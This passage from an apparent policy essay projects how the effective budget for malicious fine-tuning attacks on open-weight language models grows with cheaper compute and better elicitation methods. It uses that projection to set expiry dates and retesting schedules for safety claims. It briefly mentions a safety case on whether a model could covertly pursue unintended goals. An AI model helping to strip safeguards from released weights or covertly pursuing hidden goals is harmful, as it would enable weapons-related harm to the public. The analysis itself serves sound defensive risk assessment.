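Every input is an assumption. For the first calculation, B is $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The value of b is 10, Lenstra and Verheul's default, and m is 30, based on an older Epoch AI estimate that the performance per dollar of GPUs of all kinds doubled every 2.46 years. T is five years. Nobody has measured g, so the calculation uses both 1.5 and 3.

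After five years the attacker has 1.4 times as much money, and each dollar buys four times as much computing. Even with no progress in elicitation, her original $1 million budget has grown to the equivalent of $5.7 million on release day. If g is 1.5, better methods multiply this by 7.6, to about $43 million. If g is 3, they multiply it by 243, to about $1.4 billion.

The table starts from the $43 million result and changes one input at a time:

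| Change | Release-day equivalent after five years |
|---|---|
| None | $43 million |
| Attackers' money doubles every 5 years instead of 10 | $61 million |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 18 months instead of 30 | $108 million |
| No progress in elicitation (g = 1) | $5.7 million |
| Faster progress in elicitation (g = 3) | $1.4 billion |

The result depends mostly on g, the input with the least evidence behind it. A g of 1.5 is slightly below the yearly gain of 1.59 that Lenstra and Verheul assumed for factoring methods, and above the roughly 1.2 that later factoring records support. A g of 3 comes from a common estimate for training models from scratch, and may be much too high for modifying existing weights.

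### How long a tested margin lasts

The developer can also turn the sum round and ask how long a test of a given size remains sufficient. Suppose she tests the model at 100 times the assumed budget, or $100 million, and it stays below the dangerous level. Her margin lasts until E(T) reaches $100 million:

T = log(100) / log(yearly growth)

With the starting inputs, the attacker's equivalent budget grows 2.12-fold a year at g = 1.5 and 4.24-fold at g = 3. The margin therefore lasts about 6.1 years in the slower case and 3.2 years in the faster one.

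A discovery that suddenly made attacks ten times cheaper would cut these periods to about 3.1 and 1.6 years. If the discovery came after that point but before the original period ended, the claim would fail that day. By the same arithmetic, spending $1 billion on the test instead of $100 million would add only 3.1 years at g = 1.5, or 1.6 years at g = 3.

### Better-supported inputs

Of the inputs, m most clearly needs changing. In Epoch AI's newer series, computing per dollar grows 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, which gives a doubling time of about 22 months instead of 30. Moving from one end of the series' 90% confidence interval to the other changes the five-year result by a factor of 2.7, which is modest compared with the uncertainty in g.

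*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* provides some reference points for B, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million, and a budget above $10 million suggests a state or something close to one. The sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. These are mostly the costs of whole operations, so $1 million for computing alone is a generous budget for a terrorist group, though a small one for a company that retrains a model and publishes the result.

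No other value for g has better support, so the table keeps both guesses and adds a case with no progress, which would fit the flat scores on knowledge tests. The revised figures use m = 22.4, and the last column assumes the tenfold discovery comes early.

| g | E(5), starting inputs | E(5), revised | 100-fold margin lasts, starting inputs | 100-fold margin lasts, revised | Revised, after a tenfold discovery |
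|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.7 million | $9.1 million | 13.3 years | 10.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.5 | $43 million | $69 million | 6.1 years | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 3.2 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |

Better evidence about chips barely changes the dates unless elicitation stops improving. A cipher's designer could offset even the largest increase in the table, 2,200-fold, by adding 12 bits to the key.

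The results are proportional to B. A group with $50,000 would have the equivalent of $3.4 million after five years at g = 1.5, which is within the seven-figure range OpenAI considered for gpt-oss. At g = 3, it would have the equivalent of $110 million, far above that range.

T measures the age of the weights, not how long an attacker spends on a plot. The same taxonomy cites 272 terrorism cases with usable dates, and 98% of those plots concluded within three years. So someone who attacks in 2031 with weights released in 2026 would probably have begun planning well after the release.

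### When training a replacement becomes affordable

An attacker could train an equivalent model instead of using the released weights. Suppose that training one with the dangerous capability costs $100 million on release day, and that training methods improve threefold a year while chips also get cheaper. With the starting inputs, the cost of this replacement falls about fourfold a year while the attacker's budget grows by 7%. After about 3.2 years, the attacker has $1.25 million, which is enough to train the replacement.

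This matches the lifetime of the 100-fold margin at g = 3 because both calculations close a 100-fold gap at the same growth rates. But the replacement becomes affordable after 3.2 years even if g is only 1.5. At that value of g, the tested margin on the original weights lasts 6.1 years, so for roughly the last three of those years the attacker could get the capability from the replacement instead.

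*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as the access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance as training gets cheaper. The paper's historical examples fit a fourfold annual fall in cost reasonably well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price.

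For large language models, the threefold gain from methods alone is at the cautious end of the published estimates, and the $100 million starting cost may be too high. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the $3.50 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to about $7.4 million. The next table uses the revised chip trend and shows how long it takes for an attacker who starts with $1 million to be able to afford each training run:

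| Yearly gain from training methods | $100 million model | $7.4 million model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 9 months |

An attacker with a budget near the top of OpenAI's seven-figure range could already have paid for gpt-oss-120b's training run in 2025. OpenAI's assumption that its attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch therefore has to rest on skill, data and the cost of failed runs, which the formula leaves out. The table's dates are too early for an attacker who lacks the skill, the data or the money for failed runs, and perhaps about right for one who can copy published methods and train on another model's output.

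### What the projection can't predict

How much a budget multiplier raises a model's score depends on the model's cost curve. The two invented curves from the discussion of attacker budgets illustrate this, with a danger threshold of 60%. The first model's score rose by eight points with every tenfold increase in spending and reached 54% at $1 million. If that trend continued, the projected 43-fold increase in budget would take it to about 67%, above the threshold. The second model had levelled off at 40%, and the same increase would probably leave it below 42%.

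Extending a curve is also risky because a capability may appear abruptly, even though performance tends to improve smoothly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which is a direct measurement such as how well a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, which are the problems it can solve in practice. The formula treats better elicitation only as a cost saving, so it leaves out any rise in the highest score a model can reach.

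Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent. If they are not, the projection could be too high or too low. Counting the same gain in both m and g would overstate the attacker's strength. But some methods become more valuable as computing grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm worth a twofold increase in computing at 10^15 operations and a 1,000-fold increase at 10^25. If elicitation methods behave like this, a value of g measured on small attacks will be too low for large ones.

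The formula also covers only money, computing and methods. The taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes, which include knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, and access to laboratories and other equipment. A 43-fold increase in an attacker's effective computing doesn't imply a similar increase in the number of trained biologists they have. E(T) is best read as the size of the computing and fine-tuning attack that a test has to match, not as a measure of how much harm the attacker can do.

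The tests are also unsettled because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. The projection can't correct for a poor test. If testers miss a method that makes attacks ten times cheaper on release day, a 100-fold margin is really tenfold.

### Setting an expiry date

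The projection is still useful for limiting a claim. Suppose the developer with the October 2026 release tests at $10 million, ten times the budget of the attacker she has in mind. With the revised inputs, that tenfold margin lasts 1.5 years at g = 3 and 2.7 years at g = 1.5, so she can't claim that the test covers the five years to October 2031. She could instead report that known methods costing up to $10 million did not bring the model to the danger threshold, state the growth rates she assumed, and give April 2028 as the expiry date.

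She should take the date from the faster rate. If elicitation turns out to progress slowly, she will only have to repeat her tests a year or so earlier than necessary. If she wants something like NIST's deprecated stage, she could state that others rely on the claim at their own risk from April 2028, then withdraw it in mid-2029.

She should also publish the inputs before running the tests, because choosing g = 3 instead of g = 1.5 moves the expiry date by more than a year. The taxonomy similarly proposes describing attackers in advance, and compares this to the plans that medical researchers register before a trial. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss. When outside reviewers asked about attackers' resources, it clarified its assumptions and flagged "future cost estimates" for follow-up.

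Expiry dates already have some support among people who review safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The review recommends that developers tell reviewers how long a safety case is valid, justify that period, and explain what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. Developers who make an inability claim about open weights need to settle that question, because attackers can add whatever tools they like.

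For released weights, most observations that would invalidate the claim would come from outside the developer's laboratory. She could commit to suspending the claim if someone publishes a modified version that scores above the threshold, or if a new method makes attacks on similar models ten times cheaper. Such a method would use up her whole tenfold margin, so she would have no reason to wait until April 2028.

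### When the necessary test is too large

A developer may need the projection to cover five years, perhaps because she expects defences against the capability to take that long. At g = 3, she would have to spend $2.2 billion on a test, about 300 times the estimated compute cost of training gpt-oss-120b. Even the $69 million needed at g = 1.5 is nine times that cost. Fine-tuning on such a scale would amount to building a new model, so it would reveal little about the old one.

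She could run smaller tests and extend the cost curve, but extending it from $10 million to $2.2 billion would be guesswork.

An inability claim can't justify the release in that case. She could still argue from marginal risk, using separate evidence. If that fails too, and she has no other convincing argument, she should keep the weights private. This rule would block some harmless models, since a model that nobody can test at the required budget isn't necessarily dangerous. That is a good reason to choose a defensible final year rather than the latest one imaginable.

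The problem is likely to become more common as models approach dangerous levels of capability. The taxonomy quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic could rely on other safeguards.

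### Retesting the weights after release

In its framework for severe risks, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess evaluations "as needed". A fixed schedule would be better for open weights, because "as needed" lets the developer choose when to reassess, and the developer has less reason to look for bad news once a model is public.

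Regular retests cost far less than one large test on release day, because testers can use the chips and methods available at each test instead of paying to simulate them in advance. With the revised inputs and g = 3, a release-day test covering only the next year would cost $4.7 million, and a test at the end of the fourth year, covering the fifth, would cost $6.2 million. Five yearly tests would cost about $27 million, compared with $2.2 billion for covering all five years in advance. Testers could also take longer than the 14 working days that OpenAI allowed for carrying out reviewers' proposals on gpt-oss.

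Retests would also let the developer measure g instead of guessing it. Suppose that reaching a certain score costs $1 million on release day and $100,000 two years later. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 2.1, which leaves a factor of about 4.8 for better methods, or a g of about 2.2. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts only 1.9 years. A developer who had assumed g = 1.5 and promised 2.7 years would learn from the two-year retest that the margin had already run out.

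For a closed model, yearly tests could largely replace the long forecast, because the developer can restrict the model when it fails one. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict it after release. Testing year by year saves her a great deal of money, but it means she makes the irreversible decision to release based on the first test alone. Later tests can help her maintain a claim about the model, but they can't replace the margin she needed before release.

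A failed retest is still useful. It can prompt hosting platforms to look for dangerous modified versions, laboratories and DNA suppliers to tighten their checks, and software companies to speed up their repairs. It also warns other developers whose models have similar weaknesses. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the strongest models use them to build defences before weaker models become a threat, although in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even then. The testers would have to be careful about what they publish, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it. OpenAI described its fine-tuning of gpt-oss only in outline and did not release the modified weights. None of these responses withdraws the original weights, so anyone who saved a copy can still repeat the attack found in the retest.
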